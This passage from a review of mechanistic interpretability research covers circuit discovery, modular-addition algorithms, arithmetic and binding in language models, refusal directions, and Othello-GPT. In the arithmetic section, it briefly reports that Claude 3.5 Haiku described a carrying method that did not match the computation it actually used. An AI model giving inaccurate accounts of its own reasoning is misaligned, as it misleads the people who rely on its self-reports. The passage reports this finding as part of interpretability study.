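The circuits differed, and those from the same band resembled each other slightly more than those from different bands. Structure alone would have suggested that models handle rare and common words with partly separate circuits. To test this, the researchers started from the edges that appeared in all five conditions, added the edges that ACDC had selected for one condition only, and measured how much accuracy improved:

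$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

The scores ranged from 81% to 97%, whereas edges that served only rare words would score near 0. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 on the others.

Two further tests supported the same conclusion. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers replaced the internal state at the end of one prompt with the state from a prompt in another band, these models produced the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time. Swaps within a band worked no better. The shared edges also included most of the previous-token and induction heads, as the standard account of copying predicts.

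Repeated searches on the same band also returned different edges. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three repetitions, yet the circuits performed equally well on each other's test prompts. This helps explain why the intersection shrinks in Chen and colleagues' work. If a search can leave out any edge that has a substitute, the intersection of many runs will lose most of the shared structure even when every run has found the same computation. In the largest Pythia model, the edges common to all five conditions kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy, while those common to at least three kept nearly all of it.

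Much earlier work could not have revealed this, because it scored circuits by whole components. If a head contributed one selected edge, the test kept all of its outgoing edges, including those the search had rejected. Any comparison of circuits scored this way therefore partly reflects edges that were never selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this method with keeping only the selected edges, using the edges common to all conditions. Keeping whole components raised accuracy by between 22 and 85 percentage points. In the largest model, accuracy rose from about 12% to about 97%.

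A finding of no difference is convincing only if the method can detect differences. The researchers therefore trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt; after another, it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate ablation test confirming that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different rules shared 21%. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

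The evidence for a single mechanism is strong for this task, with some reservations. Whole circuits did not transfer equally well in both directions. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92% on more common ones, but circuits from more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, and the pattern mostly reversed when they repeated the study on subject–verb agreement, where transfer efficiency was 94% or higher. The method also keeps or removes each edge for the whole prompt, so it would miss bands that use the same edge at different positions. The main reservation is that the researchers chose copying because it holds the required computation fixed. Their result shows that different circuits need not be different mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a richer task such as IOI has only one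 mechanism.

### How different circuits can be one computation

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that four heads in a model all copy "Mary" to the output, each adding 2 points to her lead over "John", and that a circuit counts as faithful once it reaches 4 points. Any two heads are enough, so there are six smallest circuits. The circuit with heads 1 and 2 shares no heads with the circuit with heads 3 and 4. A method that discards heads one at a time will keep whichever two it examines last. The six circuits form an equivalence class because they score the same on any test of accuracy. But the intact model uses all four heads in the same way, so "four heads copy the name" describes it better than any of the six circuits does.

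Now suppose heads 3 and 4 instead suppress the name that occurs twice. The edge counts, the overlap and the accuracy on the original prompts could stay the same, but there would now be two computations. To tell the cases apart, a researcher needs prompts on which copying and suppression lead to different answers, or a test that swaps internal states between the two routes.

"One mechanism", in the sense that Bayat Makou and colleagues support, therefore means a single algorithm rather than a single set of edges. It means that circuits found under one condition work under the others, and that the internal states they produce are interchangeable. The claim covers only the conditions tested, because a new kind of prompt could reveal differences between circuits that had looked equivalent.

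Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches return different circuits. The search may be unstable, the model may contain several minimal subgraphs that do the same job, or it may have independent routes to the answer. They consider the first two well supported by their evidence, but they say establishing the third would require targeted ablations of several circuits. Researchers would need the same experiment to show that sheaves are separate mechanisms in the working model.

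Conversely, one circuit can contain two mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed two tasks in one dataset, addition and remembering which object is in which box, and ran an ordinary circuit search on it. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the circuit for addition was useless on the box task, with a faithfulness of −17%, and the box circuit reached only 12% on addition. The single circuit from the mixed data scored 92% on addition and 70% on the boxes, as good as or better than the specialised circuits. Nearly all of its edges came from one or both of them. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism.

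Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote variants of four tasks, such as IOI with three people instead of two or IOI in the passive voice, and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs across three models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. A one-way result is ambiguous because one circuit may include the other. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence for separate mechanisms, and four of them were among the 21 IOI pairs. All nine copying pairs transferred in both directions. These results agree with the Pythia results and suggest that a single mechanism may explain copying but not IOI.

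The 2022 account of IOI has thus narrowed to a well-tested description of how GPT-2 small uses 26 heads to handle sentences from 15 templates. This description doesn't identify a unique set of connections, and it may not extend to sentences of the same kind with a different form. The number of circuits a search returns also doesn't show how many mechanisms there are, because a search can return many circuits for one mechanism or a single circuit that contains two.

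### Refusal as one direction or several

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space governs whether a chat model refuses a request. This claim has also narrowed, because later work found several refusal directions, but the idea of a common control over refusal has partly survived. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of questions too vague to answer. In a model with 9 billion parameters, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles, and several pairs were close to 0. The directions are therefore distinct, though most are much closer to each other than random directions in a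 space with thousands of dimensions would be. Some of that closeness may come from the measurement, because most of the directions were computed as differences from the same set of ordinary prompts. Amplifying any of the 11 had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that the directions share, alongside others specific to a topic or style.

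## From toy networks and short inputs to large models

Researchers usually work out a mechanism in a network small enough to take apart, or on prompts short enough to control. Most readers care about the result only if something like it happens in large models that process ordinary text. Some parts of a result carry over to those models much better than others. The most thoroughly studied example is modular addition in toy networks, where researchers revised the account several times before anyone asked whether it applied to language models.

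### The clock

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it got the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

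By examining the trained weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats numbers as angles. It uses a handful of frequencies k, each of which sets an angular step $w_k = 2\pi k/P$. The computation has three steps:

1. The embedding, which turns each token into a list of numbers, places a at the point $(\cos w_k a, \sin w_k a)$ on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points into the point for the sum. If α stands for the angle $w_k a$ and β for $w_k b$, the coordinates of that point are

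$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\sin\beta + \sin\alpha\cos\beta$$

3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c a score that adds up $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ over the frequencies. Each cosine is largest when c is the right answer.

On a twelve-hour clock with k = 1, the number 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their angles add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Candidate 1 therefore scores 1, candidate 2 scores cos 30° ≈ 0.87, and candidate 7, on the opposite side, scores −1.

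With 113 numbers on the circle and a single frequency of k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbour 0.998, which is too close to separate them reliably. The trained network used five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

The evidence was unusually complete. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs, and replacing the outputs with that sum lowered the loss on pairs outside the training set. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while ablating all the others improved it slightly. Later authors named the network's method the clock algorithm.

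### The pizza

Step 2 of the clock multiplies values that depend on a by values that depend on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by weights that depend on the input. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) held the attention weights constant, so the network could only add the two points before the MLP layer. These networks still learned to add perfectly modulo 59, but by a different method.

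They average the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint lies inside the circle, and all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The possible answers thus divide the disc into slices, like a pizza, and the MLP layer works out which slice the midpoint is in. For one frequency, the scores of the two algorithms are

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$
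$$Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\left(w_k\tfrac{a-b}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the twelve-hour clock, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both equal 1. Since 6 and 7 are neighbours, their factor is cos 15° ≈ 0.97. For 10 and 3, which are seven hours apart, it is only 0.26. For 9 and 3 it is zero, because the midpoint of two opposite points is the centre, which lies on every line through the centre. The clock algorithm would handle all three sums equally well.

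Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the algorithms apart. When they isolated single circles in a fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. One circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of sums, but three reached 91.4%, because each circle fails on different pairs. An ordinary transformer cut down to three circles still scored 100%. As the researchers moved gradually from fixed to learned attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock over a narrow range, and wider networks switched closer to learned attention.

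Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that had learned the task passed a strict test for circular embeddings, as did 6% to 12% of deeper ones. The others arranged numbers along lines or in Lissajous curves. Plotting sine waves of different frequencies against each other produces such curves, so some of these networks may be less unusual than the percentages suggest. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists Zhong and colleagues' work among the studies that make circular structure "a robust empirical regularity".

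The pizza account left open how an MLP layer turns a midpoint into an answer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found that the layer approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, and k is the angular step. Each neuron has its own phase φ and contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so the sum over all neurons approximates the integral. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers. They also found that pizza networks use weaker waves at twice each main frequency. These waves help with pairs on opposite sides of the circle and make the networks' outputs resemble a clock's more closely than the simple formula predicts.

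### A universal algorithm for groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means performing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one algorithm for all finite groups. Mathematicians can represent each element a of a group by a matrix ρ(a), in such a way that multiplying the matrices combines the elements. According to the proposal, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by

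$$\mathrm{tr}\left(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\right)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when c is the right answer, because the three matrices then cancel out. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the clock is a special case.

In a small network trained on the 120 rearrangements, traces from two families of matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Ablating the components required by the algorithm destroyed performance, while ablating the rest did not reduce it.

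Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the same setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that the input to each neuron's ReLU took only a few distinct values. Each value was shared by a whole coset, a block of related group elements such as "all rearrangements that put object 5 in first place". Typically, the contributions of the two inputs to a neuron cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement puts a certain object in a certain place. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any of the 120 rearrangements.

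Stander and colleagues then reviewed each piece of the earlier evidence. The match between outputs and traces also follows from their account, because the trace correlates with the number of cosets that two elements share. The ablation results fit both accounts. They found no stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except in one trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

If a neuron only needs to signal whether its input is zero, as their own account holds, ReLU wastes information by discarding negative inputs. Their account, unlike the matrix account, predicts that replacing ReLU with a function that makes negative inputs positive should help, even though the network never trained with that function. With this replacement, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell across 128 networks.

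Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, considered both accounts incomplete. They found that the matrices do have a role, since they describe how group elements shuffle a small set of vectors that the network has learned. To compare explanations, they turned each one into a program that reads a network's weights and guarantees a minimum accuracy in less time than trying every input would take. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for fewer than half (45%) of the networks they trained on the 120 rearrangements. The two older explanations by themselves gave no useful guarantee for any network.

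The 2023 proposal therefore holds mainly as a description of the outputs. Its claim that the network multiplies matrices internally, which is what made the proposal an algorithm, has not held up.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

By 2024 researchers had described clocks, pizzas and cosets in small networks that learn closely related tasks. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that all three are versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem replaces a large remainder problem with several small ones. Suppose a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that leave each remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 in both cosets.

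This works because 91 = 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 has no such factors, yet networks add modulo 59 without trouble. McCracken and colleagues propose that these networks use approximate cosets, sets of numbers that produce similar but not identical responses in a neuron. Modulo 59, a neuron whose wave has frequency 2 and peaks at 0 responds almost as strongly to 29 and 30, and slightly less to 1 and 58. Its response narrows the answer to such a set. Neurons with other frequencies pick out other sets, and their combined responses identify the right answer.

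A theorem in the paper estimates how many frequencies this takes. If a network uses m random frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

Here n is the modulus, and m is also the score of the right answer. Five frequencies are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of its score when n = 59, and 13 are enough when n is a million. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

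McCracken and colleagues tested the account on transformers and on networks without attention, using one to four layers and prime and composite moduli. In the networks without attention, they replaced the neurons of every layer with fitted waves and kept 100% accuracy. Transformers needed a more complicated mixture of waves after the first layer. The researchers first expected exact cosets, and the networks trained modulo 66 did tend to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets. But neurons with those frequencies otherwise behaved like the rest, which led the researchers to describe the cosets as approximate.

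### What a more abstract claim gains and loses

The restored claim is broader than the original. It covers clock and pizza networks, several depths and all the moduli tested, and it connects modular addition to the coset circuits that Stander and colleagues found for rearrangements. It also predicts how many frequencies a network will use, which the clock account did not.

In exchange, the abstract algorithm gives a researcher less information about any particular network. A pizza network with a single circle fails on opposite pairs and a clock network doesn't, but both are compatible with the abstract algorithm. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a textbook search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. Someone who wants to predict which sums a network will get wrong, or what will happen after an ablation, still needs to know the implementation.

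A claim can also become so abstract that no result could count against it. "The network combines partial clues until one answer stands out" would describe almost any network that gives the right answer. McCracken and colleagues avoid this by claiming specifically that the neurons are wave-shaped and that the number of frequencies grows with log n. The second claim does not hold for one-layer networks without a trainable embedding, which use about n/2 frequencies. The researchers don't know why adding an embedding or a second layer reduces the number so sharply. They also present universality across all groups as a conjecture, because they have not tested the groups between simple addition and full rearrangement.

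An overlapping team has since tried to unify the clock and the pizza without moving to a higher level. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the inputs to the MLP neurons across hundreds of trained networks. In both kinds of network, the inputs to neurons with the same frequency formed a flat disc, as the pizza account predicts. They found the same disc in a clock model released by Zhong and colleagues, where two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance. Networks that received the two numbers side by side formed a torus, the surface of a ring, which projects onto the disc. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

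This conclusion seems slightly too strong as a reply to Zhong and colleagues, who had distinguished the two algorithms mainly by their outputs and by how these respond to small changes in the inputs. Two networks can start from the same disc and still produce different patterns of scores. But if the conclusion holds, the original claim is wrong about the multiplication in the attention layer, while the circles, the small set of frequencies and the cosines in the output remain.

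The same ideas also extend to modular multiplication, which had seemed to require every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of coordinates. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. For example, 2 × 6 becomes 3² × 3³ = 3⁵, which is 5. When the analysis orders the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies remain and multiplication becomes addition on a circle.

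### Addition in language models

A language model that completes "36 + 59 =" has a different task, because its answers don't wrap around. It has to get the size of the sum right as well as its position on any circle. It also learned arithmetic from text in decimal notation, while learning everything else in its training data.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models with 6 to 70 billion parameters: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They used short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and analysed only those the model answered correctly. Using patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this circuit had a faithfulness of 96%, and about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%,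 accounted for most of those MLP layers' effect on the answer.

When the researchers plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers, they saw simple patterns. One neuron fired when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to the range of one operand or to its remainder after division by a small number. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the top neurons to such a pattern. Each neuron raises the scores of many wrong answers along with the right one, but only the right answer's score is raised by most of the neurons. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a single algorithm nor memorise the answers.

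In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line that tracks the number's size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced activations with the fitted helix's values, much of the causal effect remained. They proposed that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm, which turns the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b. However, they did not isolate the step in which the MLP layers carry out the trigonometry, and later work disputes that part of the toy account most.

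The same year, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They replaced the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable approximation and followed the connections between its features. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, while another used something like a lookup table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together the paths determine the answer, because if the first places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which matched neither path.

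All three accounts describe a model that combines partial information about the answer at the end, some of it about size and some of it periodic. None reports a procedure that works through the digits and carries. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that fires whenever the sum ends in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it a slice through a wave of period 10. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such waves matter, but regard them as one part of a more complex mechanism.

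The disagreement is about whether the heuristics are independent or the neurons all sample a single helix. If the heuristics are independent, there is no reason to expect one formula to predict all of them. If the neurons sample a single helix, rotating it should shift all their responses together. Ablating a group of neurons cannot settle this, even if mainly the matching sums fail, because removing one frequency from a clock algorithm would also harm some sums more than others.

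Both toy networks and language models represent numbers periodically and combine overlapping clues, but their frequencies differ. A toy network learns a few arbitrary frequencies, while the periods in language models fit decimal notation. Language models also track a number's size along a straight line, which has no counterpart in the toy account because modular addition doesn't need one. Nobody has yet shown that trigonometric identities are the main mechanism of addition in a large model.

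### Linking names to things

An explanation of how a model handles short inputs can also fail on longer inputs to the same model. To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to link Ann to pie, which researchers call binding. Earlier studies, mostly of very short lists, found that models do this by position. The model locates "pie" in the second group and returns the person from that group.

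Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this on lists of 20 groups. They compared it with two alternatives:

- A lexical mechanism searches for the group that contains the word in the question and returns the other member of that group.
- A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer itself, which the model has picked up at an earlier step.

Transformers need something like the reflexive mechanism because information only moves forward through the text. In "Tim loves tea", the numbers at "Tim" can't contain anything about tea, which comes later. So the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by looking for a name marked with "tea". It has to go to "tea" first and pick up a pointer back to "Tim".

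To separate the mechanisms, the researchers designed pairs of prompts for activation patching. In a shortened version, the main prompt lists Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The other prompt lists Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied the internal state at the last token from the second prompt into the run on the main one. If that state encodes "second group", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "Ann", the model should answer "ale", and if it points to "pie", the model should answer "pie". If the copied state has no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

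In a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, position controlled the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the one that position indicated, so position still seemed to give an approximate location. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms made up for this imprecision. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism when it came last.

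A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" itself would have the same effect in this test. The researchers therefore used a second prompt whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the main prompt. Copying the state at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to refer to in the main prompt. Copying it one layer later did, because the model had already retrieved the word by then.

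Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of group i:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the place in the list, while the other two terms add weight to a single group. The researchers fitted the formula to the Gemma model's answers and compared its predictions with the model's actual probabilities on combinations they had held back. A similarity of 1 means that the two distributions are identical:

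| Account | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as a single group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper compares the full formula's average of 0.95 with 0.44 for the earlier view, which does worse than treating every group as equally likely. That comparison is somewhat harsh because it represents the earlier view as putting all the probability on one group. The bell curve is a fairer comparison, and the two additional mechanisms still improve on it by 0.12 to 0.26. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the gain, because the formula has only 44 adjustable numbers and the data consist of 8,000 probability distributions.

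The positional account has narrowed to one of three mechanisms, and to groups near either end of a list. It looked so good at first because the lists were short, and every group in a list of two, and all but one in a list of three, is at an end. The mixture of mechanisms appeared in nine models from three families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, so model size was not the problem. The proportions do change with the input, though. As the researchers inserted more filler sentences between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise for early groups. This may partly explain why language models tend to overlook information in the middle of long texts.

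### Circuits that kept their function

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Curt Tigges and colleagues directly tested whether circuits carry over to larger models. They followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were IOI, choosing a later year, choosing a gendered pronoun, and making verbs agree with their subjects. Regardless of size, the models acquired each ability, and the kinds of attention head that support it, after a similar number of tokens.

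Individual heads were less stable. During training, a head could lose its function and another could take it over while the overall algorithm stayed the same. For IOI, later heads continued to copy the right name while others steered them away from the repeated one, even as the heads in each role changed. Larger models had circuits with more components, and the number of components fluctuated considerably during training, even when the algorithm did not change. A researcher who had only listed the heads would have concluded that the mechanism kept changing.

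This is good evidence for transfer within fairly narrow limits. The Pythia models share an architecture and were trained on the same text in the same order, so they are more alike than models from different companies. The tasks are also short and simple, and a circuit found on one set of IOI prompts doesn't always work on variants of those prompts, even in the same model. Within those limits, the result gives researchers some reason to study a small model first.

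In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the methods themselves work on a large model. They studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions, which requires it to work out the correct answer and then produce the matching letter. Activation patching and the inspection of attention patterns, both developed on far smaller models, worked without major changes. The researchers used them to find a small set of attention heads and MLP layers that write the answer. Some of the heads, which they called correct-letter heads, attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output, much as name movers copy names in GPT-2 small.

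The explanation of how these heads find the right letter carried over less well. On ordinary questions, the researchers could compress the signals that guide a head's attention into a few dimensions, which seemed to encode an option's place in the list, such as "third item". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, these dimensions explained only part of the heads' behaviour. The heads evidently also use information about the letters themselves, which a test with the standard labels can't separate from their order.

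### What tends to carry over

In these cases, the division of labour transfers most reliably. Attention moves information to the position where the model uses it, and some heads specialise in copying. This is partly because every transformer works within the same architecture, so a mechanism that follows from its constraints should appear at any size. Representations that suit the task, such as the periodic representation of numbers, also transfer fairly well.

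Findings about which components perform a function transfer worst, because training can give the same function to any of many interchangeable heads. Exact formulas fall somewhere in between. The finding that the clock's output contains cosines has held up better than the account of how the network computes them, and language models appear to use related waves with different periods.

Claims that a mechanism is the only one deserve the most caution. Small networks have less room for alternatives, as the work on induction heads suggests, and short inputs may rarely require them. In the binding studies, a model with 2 billion parameters was enough to reveal two further mechanisms once the list became longer. So for a claim based on short prompts, testing longer and more varied ones in the same model may be as informative as moving to a larger model, and it usually takes less compute.

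## From causal explanations to correlations and partial causal effects

Most of the claims discussed so far were narrowed to a smaller number or scope. Claims can also weaken in how they relate part of a model to its behaviour. Sometimes researchers claim causation from only a correlation, as with the evidence for induction heads in the largest models, and later interventions support less than they had assumed. In other cases they intervene and find a real effect, but it doesn't support the explanation they build on it. This second problem is harder to notice because the researchers have already followed the usual advice to intervene on the model, not just observe it.

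### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A probe can detect a property that has no effect on the model's output. Suppose a layer's activation consists of two numbers, u and w, and everything later in the model depends only on w. If u is +1 for landmarks in France and −1 for all others, a probe trained on u can classify every landmark correctly, but changing u won't affect the output. The nullspace of a set of weights consists of the input directions that don't affect the weights' output, and in real models it can be large. For example, an MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers internally but adds only 768 to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions inside the layer have no effect on its output.

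The model may also use something that accompanies the property. If a layer tracks whether names have French spelling, a probe for "is in France" will do well on most landmarks, even though later layers use the spelling. Joshi and colleagues describe this as an equivalence class, because probe accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that computes with a concept from one in which the concept is a by-product. Many probes can also reach the same accuracy using different directions, so a high score doesn't identify which direction to test. A researcher has to change the activation along a candidate direction and check whether the output changes as the claim predicts.

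### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment that took this second step used Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data listed only the squares played, such as F4, not the rules or the board. The model's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time afterwards.

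Memorisation could not explain this, because a copy trained without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%. The researchers therefore tested whether the model kept track of the board by training probes to predict from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

Linear probes did badly, getting at least 20% of squares wrong on the trained model and about 27% wrong on an untrained one. When the probe was a small neural network, the error fell to 1.7% on the trained model but stayed around 26% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

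To test whether the model used this representation, they adjusted its activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the unedited model made an average of 2.68 errors by this standard and the edited one made 0.12. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially convincing because the model could not have learned its responses to such boards from examples.

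The causal claim has held up, but the claim about nonlinearity has not. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the accuracy of linear probes rose from 75% to 99.6% when they were trained to classify discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Linear probes for black and white did worse because the player to move changes every turn. If one direction represents "mine", a black disc lies on its positive side when black is to play and on its negative side when white is. A linear probe has to classify both cases as black using the same direction, whereas a small neural network can compute whose turn it is and flip its output to match.

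The simpler description also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single direction at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position, about the same as the earlier method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, which left 0.02 errors. So one part of the claim failed while the rest became stronger.

Nanda and colleagues' next test did narrow the causal account. If the model works out legal moves from its board representation, that representation should be complete at an earlier layer than the moves. They looked for the first layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right and the first at which the model's top predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game onward, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often towards the end. They got a similar result when they allowed some squares to be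 wrong. Late in a game, few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the model may have a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors. The representation therefore has a causal effect throughout the game, although it is probably not the only way the model finds legal moves.

### What "world model" came to mean

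Li and colleagues presented Othello-GPT as evidence that a model trained only to predict sequences can form a world model, by which they meant an understandable model of the process that produces those sequences. The probes and edits show that Othello-GPT represents the current state of the board and uses it. They don't show that it contains something like a simulator that applies the rules of Othello to one board to compute the next, which the phrase "world model" suggests.

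Later work on how the model computes the board also fits poorly with the idea of a simulator. Researchers who began to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT in 2024 found evidence that it uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm. Nanda and colleagues had found that the model represents which discs each move flips, but its eight layers are too few to update the board by applying these flips one move at a time over as many as 60 moves.

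*MetaOthello* (2026) describes how interpretability researchers have since converged on a narrower definition of a world model, as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever generated the data. In reinforcement learning, the term instead refers to an explicit model that predicts how one state leads to the next. Othello-GPT clearly satisfies the narrower definition, which settles part of the old dispute. But the definition requires only that the state can be reconstructed, and a probe can establish this without any evidence that the model uses the representation. A model could therefore have a world model that it ignores, so the evidence for Othello-GPT goes further than the definition requires.

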